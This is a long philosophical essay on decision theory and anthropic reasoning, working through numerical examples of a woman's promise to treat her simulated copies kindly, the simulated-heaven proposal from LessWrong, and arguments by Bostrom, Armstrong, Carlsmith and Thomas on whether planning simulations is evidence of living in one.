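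Ada's copies can never repay her, but under EDT she can still have a reason to treat them well. Oesterheld makes the general point that this kind of cooperation doesn't require reciprocity. A person helps others who can't help in return because her choice is correlated with the choices of people who can help her but whom she can't reach. The original Ada gains nothing by being kind to her copies, but she and the copies each have a reason to promise kindness because none of them knows whether she is the original.

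FDT gives the same answer, because Ada and her original use the same decision procedure. The FAQ on *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* presents EDT and FDT as different ways of taking the same acausal influence into account.

Wei Dai's 2009 post on UDT, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, describes the procedure for an AI that treats the world as a program. When the AI receives an input, it finds every place where that program calls the AI's own code with the same input, and chooses the output that gives the best result for the whole run. In Ada's case the input is Wednesday as she experiences it. In the world with copies, the program calls her code ten times with that input, including once for the woman who will later own the machine, and all ten calls return the same output.

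Dai's method uses the prior probability of 1/2 and the outcomes for everyone involved, without estimating the probability that Ada is a copy. It also needs a rule for combining the outcomes. If Ada cares about the total for all ten women, the kind policy is worth 1/2 × 85, or 42.5. If she cares about the average, it is worth 4.25. The choice between total and average thus replaces the choice between SSA and SIA. Oesterheld makes a related remark about Almond's argument, that under Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory, which uses neither SSA nor SIA, a civilization's choice affects the *fraction* of its copies that are in a given simulation.

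Experience couldn't show which theory is right. Suppose Ada promises on Wednesday and finds herself in a simulated paradise the next week. A follower of EDT will say the promise led her to expect this, while a follower of CDT will say her original had been kind anyway and she would have woken up in paradise whatever she had decided. Oesterheld, quoting Yudkowsky, explains that this always happens because the theories disagree only about what would have happened if the person had chosen differently.

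The CDT verdict depends heavily on Ada being selfish. Suppose instead that she values a copy's welfare at some fraction a of her own. If she is the original and the copies exist, her promise causes 90a of value to her and a loss of 5. It has no effect otherwise, so she promises if 90a is more than 5, that is, if a is above 1/18. If she cares about each copy even a tenth as much as she cares about herself, she will promise on Wednesday under any of the theories.

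Oesterheld insists on distinguishing this kindness from the kind a person adopts for her own benefit. The difference matters in practice because a self-interested reason to cooperate applies only to people whose decisions are linked to one's own, while concern for copies extends to any copy that can suffer.

By the following week, the period that was copied is over. If nothing unusual has happened to Ada, she can conclude that she is the original, or that nobody ever copied her. If she is selfish and has not yet made the promise, she has nothing to gain by making it now. Under CDT, she can only lose the 5 by promising. The same is true under EDT, because the promise would no longer be evidence of anything good in store for her. Only theories that evaluate plans from an earlier standpoint, such as FDT and UDT, still recommend kindness to copies of her from the past week.

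| When a selfish Ada considers the promise | CDT | EDT | FDT and UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the copied week | Only if the copies count as her future selves | Only if the copies count as her future selves | Only if the copies count as her future selves |
| During it | No | Yes | Yes |
| After it | No | No | Yes, if the best earlier plan included it |

Rescue simulations always fall in the last row. A woman of forty who considers rescuing herself from a wretched year at school knows that she isn't fourteen. She therefore can't be one of the copies she would be helping, and EDT gives her no selfish reason to go ahead. That may be why jimrandomh appealed to UDT, under which she should follow the plan her fourteen-year-old self would have wanted her to follow. Someone who doesn't accept UDT would have to run the rescue for the girl's sake.

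## Whether the original would keep the promise

Years after the promise, the machine arrives and Ada sits down at the controls. The copied week is long past and nothing strange happened when it ended, so she concludes that she is the original. She would now gain 5 from harsh runs and lose 5 from kind ones. On the Wednesday of that week, she thought kindness was a much better policy, but she could have predicted then that she would now think the opposite.

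This is *dynamic inconsistency*. An agent makes the plan that looks best to her, and can foresee that she will want to drop it when the time comes. This can happen even if her values stay the same. Suppose Ada has only ever wanted things to go well for whoever is making the decision. Let q be her credence that she is the original, given that the copies exist. A kind policy is worth −5q + 10(1 − q) to her, or 10 − 15q, and a harsh policy is worth 15q − 10, so kindness is better only while q is below 2/3. On Wednesday q is 1/10, which makes kindness worth +8.5 and harshness −8.5. When she is at the controls q is 1, so kindness is worth −5 and harshness +5.

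If Ada had instead come to enjoy cruelty, she might break the promise even with no idea which of the ten women she was. jimrandomh was worried about this kind of change when he said that his values shift over time. The reversal also differs from ordinary weakness of will. A dieter who gives in to a cake usually regrets it the next morning, but the older Ada doesn't expect to regret breaking her promise, because she doesn't expect to be unsure again who she is.

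The reversal also raises the promise's value on Wednesday, because the alternative to a binding promise is the harsh policy. Without one, a selfish Ada who owns the machine won't leave it switched off, since +5 is better than 0. The gap between −8.5 and +8.5 is 17, so a binding promise is worth 8.5 under SSA and about 15.5 under SIA. The earlier values of 4.25 and 7.7 came from comparing kind runs with no runs. A follower of SSA should therefore pay the lawyer's fee of 6 after all, provided the lawyer can make the promise binding.

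### Binding by outside means

The oldest remedy is to make sure that the person who made the promise can't break it, or won't want to. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, lists several ways to do this, including leaving money in escrow, committing oneself publicly, and having oneself tied to the mast like Ulysses. An agent with access to its own motives could change them. Armstrong adds that someone might just decide to be a consistent person, and make the effort.

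Escrow is the easiest of these to put in numbers. Once Ada has the machine, harsh runs are better for her than kind ones by 10, so she has to stand to lose more than that. Suppose she leaves something worth 11 with a trustee, who returns it if she runs the copies kindly or if the machine never arrives. Harsh runs now bring her 5 − 11 = −6, which is worse than the −5 she gets from kind runs. The trustee must also keep the deposit if she has the machine and runs nothing. Otherwise she would leave it switched off and lose nothing, and no copy would get the pleasant life.

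The promise that jimrandomh made needs a smaller deposit, because it leaves him free to run no copies at all. A deposit of 6 is enough to make Ada keep such a promise, because she would then get −1 from harsh runs and 0 from running nothing. But this promise achieves about half as much, since it raises the average for the ten women from −8.5 to 0 instead of to +8.5.

Escrow helps Ada because she foresees that she would break her promise without it. If she compared only the futures in which she keeps her word, the deposit would look pointless, since treating the copies kindly and getting it back is no better than treating them kindly without one. Escrow also requires that she want to be bound when she makes the deposit, and a selfish follower of CDT in the middle of the copied week doesn't. The trustee must also be able to see how the copies fare, which he can't do if the machine is in Ada's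 basement and she has told nobody about the promise.

### Counterfactual mugging

An agent who follows UDT doesn't need a trustee. The clearest example is *counterfactual mugging*, which Vladimir Nesov described on LessWrong in March 2009, a few months before Wei Dai published UDT there. A flawless predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, he gives her $10,000, but only if she would have paid the $100 on tails. The agent first learns of all this after the coin has landed tails, and must then decide whether to pay.

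Under CDT she keeps her money, because paying has no good effects. She also keeps it under EDT, because she already knows that the coin landed tails, and paying would not be evidence of anything good. Under UDT she pays, because judged from before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 1/2 × 10,000 − 1/2 × 100, or $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. If she met a hundred such predictors with a hundred separate coins, she could expect to end up about $495,000 ahead of someone who always refused.

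She pays without having promised anything or had an earlier chance to decide, because her way of choosing already covered the case. The same goes for Ada if she follows UDT and the kind policy is the best one. She will run the copies kindly whether or not she resolved to on Wednesday, so her resolution is only an accurate forecast of what she will do.

Like the agent who has seen tails, the older Ada has learned the fact that means she would lose by following through. But the agent would have received the $10,000 only in a situation that never came about, whereas Ada's copies will exist if she runs them, and they gain 90 if she gives up 5. If the older Ada cares about anyone else, that makes kindness easier to defend than paying the mugger. If she is selfish, it is harder to defend, because the $10,000 would at least have gone to the agent herself.

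UDT also doesn't specify how far back in time Ada should judge her plan from. A selfish Ada who judges it from Wednesday keeps the promise. Suppose instead that she judges it from the Sunday before the scan and counts only the woman who gets up from the scanner as her future self. Harsh runs are then worth +2.5 to her and kind runs −2.5, so she breaks the promise.

Wei Dai's AI begins with a prior that its programmers gave it, but people have no such settled starting point. As a child, Ada may have held religious beliefs that she has since given up, and she wouldn't want to be bound by what she thought best then. She could imagine a wiser child who knows about simulations but doesn't yet know which woman she will be. No such child ever existed, though, and it is hard to say what she would have planned. The difficulty is severe for rescue simulations, because a real fourteen-year-old might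 want the rescue more than anything else, or might never have heard of the idea.

### Anthropic Decision Theory

Stuart Armstrong first presented Anthropic Decision Theory (ADT) in 2011. He asks what an agent with copies should do, without settling whether SSA or SIA is correct. He starts from a principle he calls anthropic diachronic consistency, which is directly relevant to Ada's promise. Under this principle, an agent can commit herself to a future decision unless her future copy doesn't remember the commitment or has different preferences.

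The exception for lost memory comes from the Sleeping Beauty problem. On Sunday, Beauty can commit both of her later selves to a course of action, but by Monday she can't commit her Tuesday self, who will have forgotten Monday. This exception hardly affects Ada, because only the woman running the simulation has to remember the promise, and she can write it down.

The exception for different preferences is more serious, because it covers everyone who is selfish. Armstrong compares two nationalists from different countries who both believe in "my country right or wrong". They want different things, because "my" refers to a different country for each. Two selfish copies who both think "everything to me!" disagree in the same way about which outcomes are better. Armstrong also applies this to one person at different times. Ada would express her selfishness in the same words on Wednesday and years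 later, but on Wednesday "me" probably refers to a copy, and at the controls it refers to the original. Armstrong's definition counts that as a difference in preferences, so his principle doesn't entitle her to commit the older woman to the promise.

Each time Beauty wakes, Armstrong offers her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. He then works out the highest price that different Beauties would pay, to show how much depends on what an agent cares about.

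| What Beauty cares about | Highest price |
|---|---|
| A cause, to which all her winnings go | £2/3 |
| The total welfare of everyone, or of her copies | £2/3 |
| The average welfare of her copies | £1/2 |
| Herself, identified by her body | £2/3 |
| Herself, identified by her mind | £1/2 |

A Beauty who adds up the welfare of her copies and buys the coupon at a price of x loses x once on heads and gains 1 − x twice on tails. Her expected gain is 1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × 2(1 − x), or 1 − 3x/2, which is positive when x is below 2/3. For a Beauty who averages their welfare instead, the two gains on tails count as one, so her expected gain is 1/2 − x and she stops buying at 1/2. The first Beauty bets like someone using SIA and the second like someone using SSA, though neither has assigned a probability to being anyone in particular. Armstrong calls a Beauty copy-altruistic if she cares about her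 copies as much as herself, and she can do this without being generous to other people.

If Beauty averages over her copies and one other person, the most she will pay rises from 1/2 to 4/7, and with a very large population it comes close to 2/3. Armstrong sees a parallel with SSA, whose probabilities depend on who counts as an observer of the relevant kind.

Selfish Beauties are harder to classify because Armstrong finds two ways to be selfish. Suppose that one body belongs to Sleeping Beauty and an otherwise identical one to Snow White, and that on heads only one of them exists, with equal chances for each. A Beauty who identifies herself by her body doesn't mind what Snow White loses in a world without Beauty, so the coupon is worth 1/4 × (−x) + 1/2 × (1 − x) to her, which is positive when x is below 2/3. A Beauty who identifies herself by her mind regards whoever wakes on heads as herself,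 so the coupon is worth 1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × (1 − x) to her, which is positive when x is below 1/2.

Since one selfish Beauty can't commit another, Armstrong relies on an additional principle that agents should choose the same way in two situations if both allow the same combinations of choices by the copies, with the same payoffs for each. A defender of CDT can object that this amounts to treating the other copies' choices as linked to one's own. Armstrong answers that all selfish agents would benefit if everyone followed the principle, so they could think of it as a deal.

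Armstrong doesn't discuss promises to simulated copies, but his categories apply to Ada without much trouble. If the older Ada is copy-altruistic and adds up welfare, kind runs are worth +85 to her and harsh runs −85. If she averages, they are worth +8.5 and −8.5. Either way she ranks them as she did on Wednesday, so the promise is easy to keep. Only the selfish Ada wants to break her word, and the principle about committing one's future self doesn't cover her. The principle about linked choices doesn't cover her either, because it relies on every Beauty who wakes getting the same offer, whereas only one Ada controls the runs and her copies have no choice that could match hers.

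ADT proper is Armstrong's attempt to extend these results to agents who aren't identical. A *linking* is a restriction on the combinations of decisions that two agents can reach. It is self-confirming if believing it leads them to make it true. For example, two players in a prisoner's dilemma who both believe they will choose alike will both cooperate, which makes the belief true. If they both believe they will choose differently, they both defect, which makes the belief false. An agent who follows ADT accepts self-confirming linkings with any agent who would do the same. Armstrong doesn't claim that ADT is the ideal decision theory, and he says it still needs an agreed way of dividing the gains from cooperation. Ada's case is awkward for any such scheme because the copies receive all the gains and can't pass any back.

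Armstrong does give a reason why someone in Ada's position might have wanted the older woman to cooperate anyway. He imagines a magical brand that forces anyone who carries it to cooperate with anyone else who carries it. A causal decision theorist would refuse the brand, but a common ancestor who cared about all the agents would want every one of them to have it. Ada on the Sunday before the scan is the common ancestor of all ten women, so if she counts them all as her future selves, she would want them all to carry the brand.

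Affection may be the nearest thing to such a brand. If Ada values a copy's welfare at more than 1/18 of her own, she keeps her word at the controls, just as she was willing to promise under CDT on Wednesday. Armstrong remarks that selfishness isn't stable, since agents who can change how they define it will have a motive to do so. A selfish follower of EDT has such a motive on Wednesday, because if she cared a little about her copies, she would expect her original to care too.

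### Whether keeping it is rational

Suppose the older Ada doesn't care about the copies and nothing binds her. Critics of UDT and FDT would say that she has no reason to keep the promise, since she knows exactly what each choice will bring her. The philosopher William MacAskill holds that an agent in this position should take the best outcome. He calls this principle *Guaranteed Payoffs* and treats it as a test that any decision theory has to pass. On this view, Ada may have been right to make the promise, but she would still be wrong to keep it. Similarly, if a billionaire paid people to believe that the Moon is hollow, it could be sensible to take a pill that produced the belief, but the belief would still be false.

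MacAskill's own example against FDT is harsher. An agent must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box costs her a small sum. The left-hand box is free, but she can see a bomb in it that will burn her to death if she takes it. A predictor, now dead, put the bomb there because he predicted that she would take the right-hand box, and he is wrong only once in a trillion trillion times. Under FDT she takes the left-hand box anyway. If her policy is to take it even when she sees a bomb, the predictor will almost certainly leave the bomb out and she will save the small sum, which makes the policy worth a tiny risk of death. MacAskill thinks she should take the right-hand box, because she can see the bomb in the other one.

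Defenders of FDT deny that it throws away guaranteed payoffs. They argue that Parfit's hitchhiker is wrong to imagine that refusing to pay would leave her in the city with her thousand dollars. If the driver reads people accurately, nobody who would refuse to pay ever gets to the city. When she imagines refusing, she should imagine dying in the desert, which is far worse than paying a thousand dollars.

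That argument doesn't carry over to Ada. No driver read her face on Wednesday, and nothing in her life since then has depended on whether she would keep her word. Treating the copies harshly would be consistent with everything she has seen. To keep the promise on selfish grounds, she needs the stronger reasoning of the counterfactual mugging, in which an agent gives weight to situations she knows she isn't in. So someone could reasonably pay the driver and still treat the copies harshly.

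Much of this dispute may be about the word "rational". Both sides agree that it was good for the younger Ada to make the promise if she would later keep it, that the ability to keep such promises is useful, and that she should have bound herself if she could. They still disagree about whether keeping the promise is rational, or irrational but the result of a disposition worth having. The label might not matter much for the hitchhiker, as long as she pays, but it could matter to the copies, because the older Ada may decide what to do by asking which act is rational.

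A recent proposal treats UDT and FDT as theories of commitment rather than rivals of CDT. Decision theory would then be about which choices are rational, and commitment theory about when to make one's future self choose otherwise. The proposal recommends making one general commitment, as soon as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to have bound oneself to do. Someone who has made it pays the mugger and the driver out of something like loyalty to her earlier self. She doesn't have to claim that paying changes the past, or even that it is rational. This describes the older Ada's situation well, since her Wednesday self was relying on the woman at the controls and would be let down if she broke the promise.

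The proposal has a gap that matters more for Ada than for most people. A follower of CDT makes the general commitment for its effects, so she has reason to cover only those who will predict or copy her *after* she makes it, not a predictor who studied her the day before. The usual reply is that hardly anyone has ever modelled a human being closely enough for this to matter. But a future simulator with good enough records could do so, and could start the copied period before the day of the commitment. The general commitment would then have the same timing problem as a promise made at home.

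### The woman at the controls may be a copy

So far the older Ada has assumed that she is the original. But she knows only that she is not a copy whose simulation ended after that one week. A simulator who wanted a longer record might have reproduced the following years too, including the day the machine arrived. In that case she is a copy at simulated controls, and how she fares depends on a choice that a woman one level up has made or will make.

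Let s be her credence that this is so. Suppose that the woman above has the same options and stakes and makes the same choice, and that a copied Ada really runs her own simulations and gains or loses by them as the original does. Kind runs are then worth −5 + 10s and harsh runs 5 − 10s, so she should be kind if s is more than 1/2. If the simulator instead stops reproducing her life as soon as she presses the button, a copied Ada never bears the loss from her own choice. Kind runs are then worth −5(1 − s) + 10s, or 15s − 5, and she should be kind if s is more than 1/3. That is the same threshold as before, since q was 2/3.

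These figures assume that the two women always choose alike. Suppose instead that they match 90 percent of the time, and that the copied Ada runs her own simulations. Choosing kindness then raises the chance of a kind simulator from 10 to 90 percent, which is worth 0.8 × 20, or 16, to a copy. Ada gives up 10 by being kind, so s has to be more than 10/16, or 62.5 percent, for kindness to be the better choice. If they match only 75 percent of the time, kindness is worth just the 10 she gives up, so even an Ada who was certain of being a copy would gain nothing overall.

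Under SSA, her credence that she is simulated can't exceed her prior probability that someone simulates this very moment of her life, so it can reach a half only if she already thinks that more likely than not. Under SIA, it exceeds a half if the prior probability times the number of copies is more than 1, as with a one-in-ten chance of eleven copies. A working machine in front of her is good evidence that such simulations are possible. But a simulator who only wanted to study one week of her life wouldn't simulate the decades that followed.

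Under EDT, the older Ada can use this reason directly, because running the copies kindly is evidence that the woman above is kind to her own copies. This changes the earlier verdict that EDT gives her no reason to promise or to be kind after the copied week, which depended on her being sure that she was the original. Under FDT she can use it too, if the woman above decides by the same procedure. Under UDT she may not need it, though it would answer the complaint that she is sacrificing for women she knows she isn't. The reason is less secure than a promise, because it would disappear if she became almost certain that she lived in base reality.

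Under CDT her choice has no effect on the level above, so she can't use this reason in the ordinary case. A possible exception comes from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's treatment of Newcomb's problem in *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*. A predictor who is never wrong may have to run a simulation so exact that the person choosing can't tell whether she is the real chooser or the simulated one. If she is the simulated one, taking one box *causes* the predictor to put the million in the real box. Suppose she thinks the two are equally likely and cares only about what the real chooser wins. Taking one box gains a million if she is the simulation and gives up a thousand if she is the real chooser, so on average it is better by $500,000 − $500, or $499,500.

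But this only works if the simulated chooser cares about the real one's winnings. If each of them is selfish and the predictor deletes the simulation afterwards, the simulated chooser has nothing to gain and the real one does better by taking both boxes, so a selfish follower of CDT takes both. The selfish Ada may have something to gain, because if she is a copy, the woman running the simulation can make her future good or bad. But pressing a button at simulated controls causes her to fare well only if that woman is watching and treats copies as they treat their own. If Ada thought this likely enough, CDT would give her a reason to be kind, but that reason wouldn't come from her promise.

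### A promise from someone who can't bind herself

The LessWrong member who told jimrandomh that people can't easily pre-commit to anything had a point. A pre-commitment in the strict sense fixes what a person will do. An AI that can edit its own code might make one, but people have resolve, habits and a sense of honour, which work some of the time. Ada may also be thirty years older when she runs the simulation than she was on her Wednesday at home.

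A promise of this kind can still be worth something. Suppose that without a promise the older Ada would run the copies kindly with probability k₀ and harshly otherwise, and that the promise raises the probability of kindness to k. Since the gap between the two policies is 17, the value of the promise on Wednesday is

P × 17 × (k − k₀)

where P is again her credence that she is in the world with copies. If the promise raises the chance of kindness from 10 to 30 percent, it is worth 1.7 under SSA and about 3.1 under SIA. Ada will probably break it, and it was still worth making if it cost her nothing. The lawyer's fee of 6 is another matter. To justify that, the promise has to raise the chance by about 71 percentage points under SSA, or 39 under SIA.

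However, this shouldn't give Ada much comfort. With a 30 percent chance of kindness, her expected treatment in the world with copies is 0.3 × 8.5 − 0.7 × 8.5, or −3.4. It becomes positive only when she is more likely than not to keep her word. A weak promise makes her prospects less bad, but it doesn't give her jimrandomh's heaven.

Since her resolve is limited, she should also be careful about how much she promises. Suppose breaking any promise would cost the older Ada 7 in guilt. If she promised kind runs, she gets −5 by keeping her word and 5 − 7, or −2, by running the copies harshly, so she breaks the promise and it achieves nothing. If she promised only not to run harsh simulations, breaking her word still gets her −2, but leaving the machine off gets her 0, so she leaves it off. The smaller promise is then worth 1/2 × 8.5, or 4.25, under SSA. By this reckoning, jimrandomh chose a good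 form of promise for a human being, though he didn't give this reason.

The critic on LessWrong also warned against pre-committing in haste. Ada might promise to be kind when harsh runs would have been better even by her Wednesday standards. Suppose the experiments might lead to a cure worth 200 to her. In that case, harsh runs would total 110 (200 − 90) against 85 for kind ones, and a rigid promise would lose 25. In the ordinary case, a rigid promise raises the total from −85 to +85, a gain of 170, so it is better than no promise unless the cure is more than 87 percent likely (170/195). She could do better by making an exception for very large gains, but the older Ada would decide whether a gain was large enough, when she would want the answer to be yes.

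Ada has some evidence about how likely she is to keep the promise, because she remembers how she behaved when nobody was checking and keeping her word had become inconvenient. Her copies remember the same occasions, so they can make the same estimate.

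## Making good simulations in the hope of being in one, 2015–2021

Ada's promise covers only copies of Ada. In 2015, the LessWrong user crmflynn proposed a version for people who don't plan to copy anybody. Under this proposal, humanity would one day run simulations of entirely new people, who would live lives something like ours, die, and wake up in a long and pleasant afterlife. If civilizations like ours tend to do this, perhaps one already has, and we are living in its simulation.

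Almond had made much the same argument five years earlier, assuming that EDT is correct. Most of crmflynn's argument relies only on the fact that some people think like Almond, so it doesn't need to assume a decision theory.

### A long but finite heaven

Many people act to fit an outcome that is already fixed. In a survey that crmflynn cites, 348 people with doctorates in philosophy took one box in Newcomb's problem and 458 took both. Calvinists believe that God has already decided whom to save, yet many of them still go to church and pray. Most people would also like an afterlife, particularly one with the friends and relatives they have lost. It seems possible for a simulation to include both a world like ours and a heaven that its inhabitants enter when they die. The heaven would be finite but could last far longer than the lives before it.

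The next step, as in Almond's argument, is that if we are heading towards building simulations with heavens, we should be more confident that others have already built them and that we live in one of theirs. People who take one box will therefore see a personal reason to help build them.

People who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem reject this reasoning, but crmflynn argues that they should still raise their credence that they are in a simulation. An onlooker who sees a woman leave with only one of Newcomb's boxes should expect her to be rich, whatever he thinks of her reasoning. Similarly, a two-boxer who learns that a determined minority wants to build simulated heavens has learned what people with this technology are likely to do, and crmflynn concludes that "this probably happened before, one level up".

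He imagined a secular movement growing from this. After a death, mourners might donate to a think tank that promotes such simulations or works to prevent human extinction, "partially symbolically, partially hopefully". The movement could also appeal to people who only want to be kind, since the new people might have much better lives than children born on Earth. Others might contribute a little as a gamble, even if they think it very unlikely that one-boxers are right, for a chance at trillions of lifetimes.

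In an update to his post, crmflynn illustrated the effect with a Sleeping Beauty who reads LessWrong, using made-up numbers for her credence that she lives in a simulation of any kind.

| What Beauty has learned | Her credence |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet about the simulation argument | 0.0000000001% |
| The simulation argument | 1% |
| crmflynn's proposal | 2% |
| Many people are raising money and lobbying governments for it | 4% |
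| Humanity has survived the arrival of superintelligent AI and built the simulations, but not started them | 20% |
| The simulations are running | 50% |
| There are trillions of them | 60% |
| 99% of them survive their own superintelligent AI and produce simulations in turn | 95% |

The movement's fundraising and lobbying add only two percentage points. Most of the rise comes from humanity surviving long enough to build the machines and from what happens inside them afterwards, which is why crmflynn called an existential catastrophe the greatest threat to this hope.

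The update also corrected several readers who thought he wanted to recreate the dead, or to prepare a place into which living people could upload themselves. He doubted that anyone could recreate a particular dead person. Each simulation would contain new people, who would stay in it and move intact from its first part to its second. If we live in such a simulation, our dead have already moved to its second part, but if we live in base reality, nothing we build will bring them back.

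### The objections on LessWrong

The most persistent critic, a two-boxer, said that our world either is a simulation or isn't, and that nothing we do now can change which. crmflynn agreed, and compared the question to a shuffled deck of cards. The chance that the bottom card is the queen of hearts starts at 1 in 52. After someone turns over 27 other cards without finding it, the chance is 1 in 25, although the bottom card hasn't changed.

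The critic then asked why a longing for simulated heavens should count as evidence when a belief in astrology doesn't. Many people's belief in Islam makes a future caliphate more likely, he said, but it has little bearing on whether Allah is watching us now. This objection is harder to answer. Our wishes plainly affect what humanity will build, but they are evidence about who built *our* world only if its builders resemble us, as crmflynn assumes in the phrase about one level up.

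Another commenter accepted that the builders' wishes were evidence, but thought the evidence very weak, since our descendants might never have enough computing power. If they did, he expected them to make new minds who could share their much better virtual world, and he saw no reason to start those minds in a dull copy of the early twenty-first century. The proposal's reason is an odd one: the new people must spend some time in a world like ours because otherwise their existence would not be evidence about whether we are in a simulation. Their harder first lives serve the builders' hopes, and a builder who cared only about the new people would presumably start them in heaven.

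A third commenter compared the plan to cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma in the hope that the other player is superrational, which he said doesn't work. Cooperating may well work with an exact twin, as the earlier examples showed, but the founders of a movement on Earth are nothing like exact twins of the unknown builders of our world.

Someone who liked the idea also objected that if simulations with heavens are so common, and the heavens last so long, we should expect to find ourselves in heaven already. The objection is closely related to cases about Adam and Eve that Bostrom had published more than a decade earlier.

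### Adam and the deer

The cases appear in *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, a chapter of Bostrom's book *Anthropic Bias* (2002). Bostrom tests what happens if people reason as though they were random samples from all the observers who will ever exist, which is the self-sampling assumption (SSA) in its broadest form.

Adam and Eve are the only people so far. They know that they are certain to conceive a child if they try, and that if they have one, they will have billions of descendants. Adam is tired of hunting, so they firmly resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning. The chance of such a deer is ordinarily about one in ten thousand. If no deer comes, there will be, say, two billion people, and the chance of being one of the first two is one in a billion. If a deer comes, Adam and Eve will be the only people who ever live, so the chance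 of being one of the first two is 1. Adam therefore compares 1/10,000 × 1 with roughly 1 × 1/1,000,000,000. The odds favour the deer by 100,000 to 1, so he can expect one to appear without hunting for it.

In a variant, Adam has already shuffled a deck of cards, and Eve "chooses" the top card by resolving to have a child unless it is the queen of spades. In another, which people might one day be able to carry out, a world government called UN++ learns of a series of possible dangerous gamma-ray bursts, each 90 percent likely. It resolves that for every burst that occurs, it will settle enough of space to multiply the number of humans who ever live. By Adam's reasoning, it can then be confident that the bursts won't happen.

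Adam seems to have psychokinetic powers, and Eve to have changed the past. Bostrom replies that the resolution is only an indicator, as a falling barometer indicates rain without causing it. He adds that if a real Adam had tried this, almost certainly no deer would have come. We know that because billions of people came after him, but Adam doesn't know they will exist, so his confidence is reasonable on his evidence, though mistaken. Any rule of probable reasoning will mislead people in very unusual positions, such as being one of the first two humans. *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, which also discusses the gamma-ray case, is more accepting of backward causation and finds no compelling reason to reject it as long as nobody can use the earlier effect to prevent its later cause.

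Bostrom says that non-causal decision theories favour adopting the world government's plan if the bursts would be bad enough. Under causal decision theory, the plan is pointless unless one holds a theory of causation on which such a string of coincidences counts as causation. In that case, he thinks the government ought to do whatever it first guesses it will do.

So a heaven-builder, too, could reason correctly from her evidence and be wrong. But her plan also differs from Adam's in what the people it creates would know. Adam's descendants would know that they weren't Adam. This is why, under SSA, his being at the beginning is evidence against his having many descendants, since hardly anyone in a populous world would be in that position. The people in crmflynn's simulations can't tell, during their first lives, that they aren't in base reality. A world with a great many of them is therefore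 full of people in the builder's position, so she has no reason to be surprised that she is in it too.

But once those people reach heaven, they do know. Suppose that the afterlife lasts a thousand times as long as the life before it, and that one should reason as a random sample from all *moments* of experience. Then only one moment in 1,001 comes before death, so our still being here is 1,001-to-1 evidence against the hypothesis that everyone like us goes to heaven. Someone who began by giving that hypothesis even odds would end up giving it about 0.1 percent. The fan who thought we ought to be in heaven already was reasoning this way, as Adam does.

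If one samples only from moments that seem to come before any afterlife, the years in heaven drop out of the calculation. They also drop out under SIA, which gives a world extra weight for containing more moments like ours, because moments in heaven aren't like ours. Under SIA, Adam's descendants cancel out too, and the chance of his deer appearing goes back to one in ten thousand. Bostrom found the advice to Adam counterintuitive enough to want a theory in which one needn't always sample from everybody. Anyone who relies on crmflynn's plan has to reject the broadest form of SSA.

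### When a decision to simulate is evidence

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an assessment of simulation arguments, describes a case in which planning to make simulations is clearly evidence of being in one. A scientist has built a scanner that records what people experience in a certain white room. The room has a red button. According to a sign, pressing it will create nine simulations of people who feel exactly as you do now if you aren't simulated, and will do nothing if you are. The scientist goes in, planning to press it. Carlsmith thinks she should be about 90 percent confident that she is simulated. If she had planned to leave the button alone, there would presumably be no copies, and she could be confident that she was the original.

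Her intention gives her evidence because the simulations reproduce the moment at which she has it. The same was true of Ada's Wednesday. But crmflynn's simulations contain new people, and a builder can check the list of inhabitants and see that she isn't on it. Thomas (2021), in *Simulation Expectation*, notes that discovering many simulations could hardly make it likely that one lives in one of *those*, except possibly when they contain duplicates of oneself, as in the case of Dr. Evil. The discovery has to count as evidence about other simulations, which somebody else runs.

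Bostrom and Greene both hold that a person who found a secret laboratory running vast numbers of simulated worlds, or who was about to run them herself, should become confident that she is simulated. Thomas doubts this. Following the philosopher Peter Lewis, he argues that most simulated worlds probably contain no simulations of their own. If an original world runs 100 simulated ones, each of those runs another 100, and the process stops there, there are 10,101 worlds and only 101 of them contain simulations. The original world is certain to contain simulations, while only about 1 percent of the simulated worlds do. So finding the laboratory favours being in the original world by about 100 to 1.

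Whether her credence rises or falls overall depends on what she was unsure of beforehand. (These figures extend Thomas's example and aren't his.) If she already knew about all 10,101 worlds, her credence that she is simulated falls from 99.99 percent to 100/101, or about 99 percent. If she instead gave even odds to this arrangement and to a single world with no simulations, then under SSA she starts at about 50 percent and rises to 99 percent, because the laboratory rules out the single world. Under SIA she starts at 99.98 percent and falls to 99 percent. The dispute is therefore again partly about SSA and SIA, and Bostrom and Greene are right in the case of a follower of SSA who seriously doubts that anyone ever runs simulations.

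The same test works for starting a movement. Suppose Beauty is 10 percent confident that she lives in a simulation with a heaven. Suppose also that people in such simulations start movements to build more of them 80 percent of the time, and everyone else does so 20 percent of the time. If her world starts one, her credence rises to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or about 31 percent. Now suppose that the simulators, to save computing time, always end the first part before its inhabitants can build anything. If Beauty lives to see a working machine, her credence drops to zero. In crmflynn's table, her credence instead rises sharply when the machines start, and the last step explicitly assumes that simulations produce simulations.

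Even so, a builder who knows that her simulations contain only strangers may have some reason to think she is simulated. Carlsmith derives this reason from the probabilities one should assign before learning anything about one's own life. Suppose a world has one original twenty-first century and nine simulated ones, and a certain bookshelf stands in exactly one of the ten. Nothing about the books marks them as original or simulated, so the shelf is equally likely to be in any of the ten centuries. Someone who sees that shelf should therefore give at most 10 percent to being in the original century of such a world. This holds for the builder even though none of the simulations she runs will contain her books.

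Carlsmith takes this further by imagining a world government that allows only simulations of squid-people. Humans might be the originals who will simulate squid-people, or another species might be simulating humans who wrongly expect to do so. If these possibilities seemed about equally likely in advance, and simulated worlds greatly outnumber original ones, humans should suspect that they are simulated. Simulating strangers in heavens, as crmflynn describes, is a much milder case than simulating squid-people.

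It is hard to decide which stories are alike enough to deserve similar odds, and Carlsmith admits that this takes judgement. He remains wary of the whole approach, and worries that a story with enough simulated people in it can seem to outweigh any amount of evidence that simulations are impossible, even if the story was very improbable to start with. He compares this to Pascal's mugging, in which someone hands over his wallet because a stranger has promised him an absurdly large reward.

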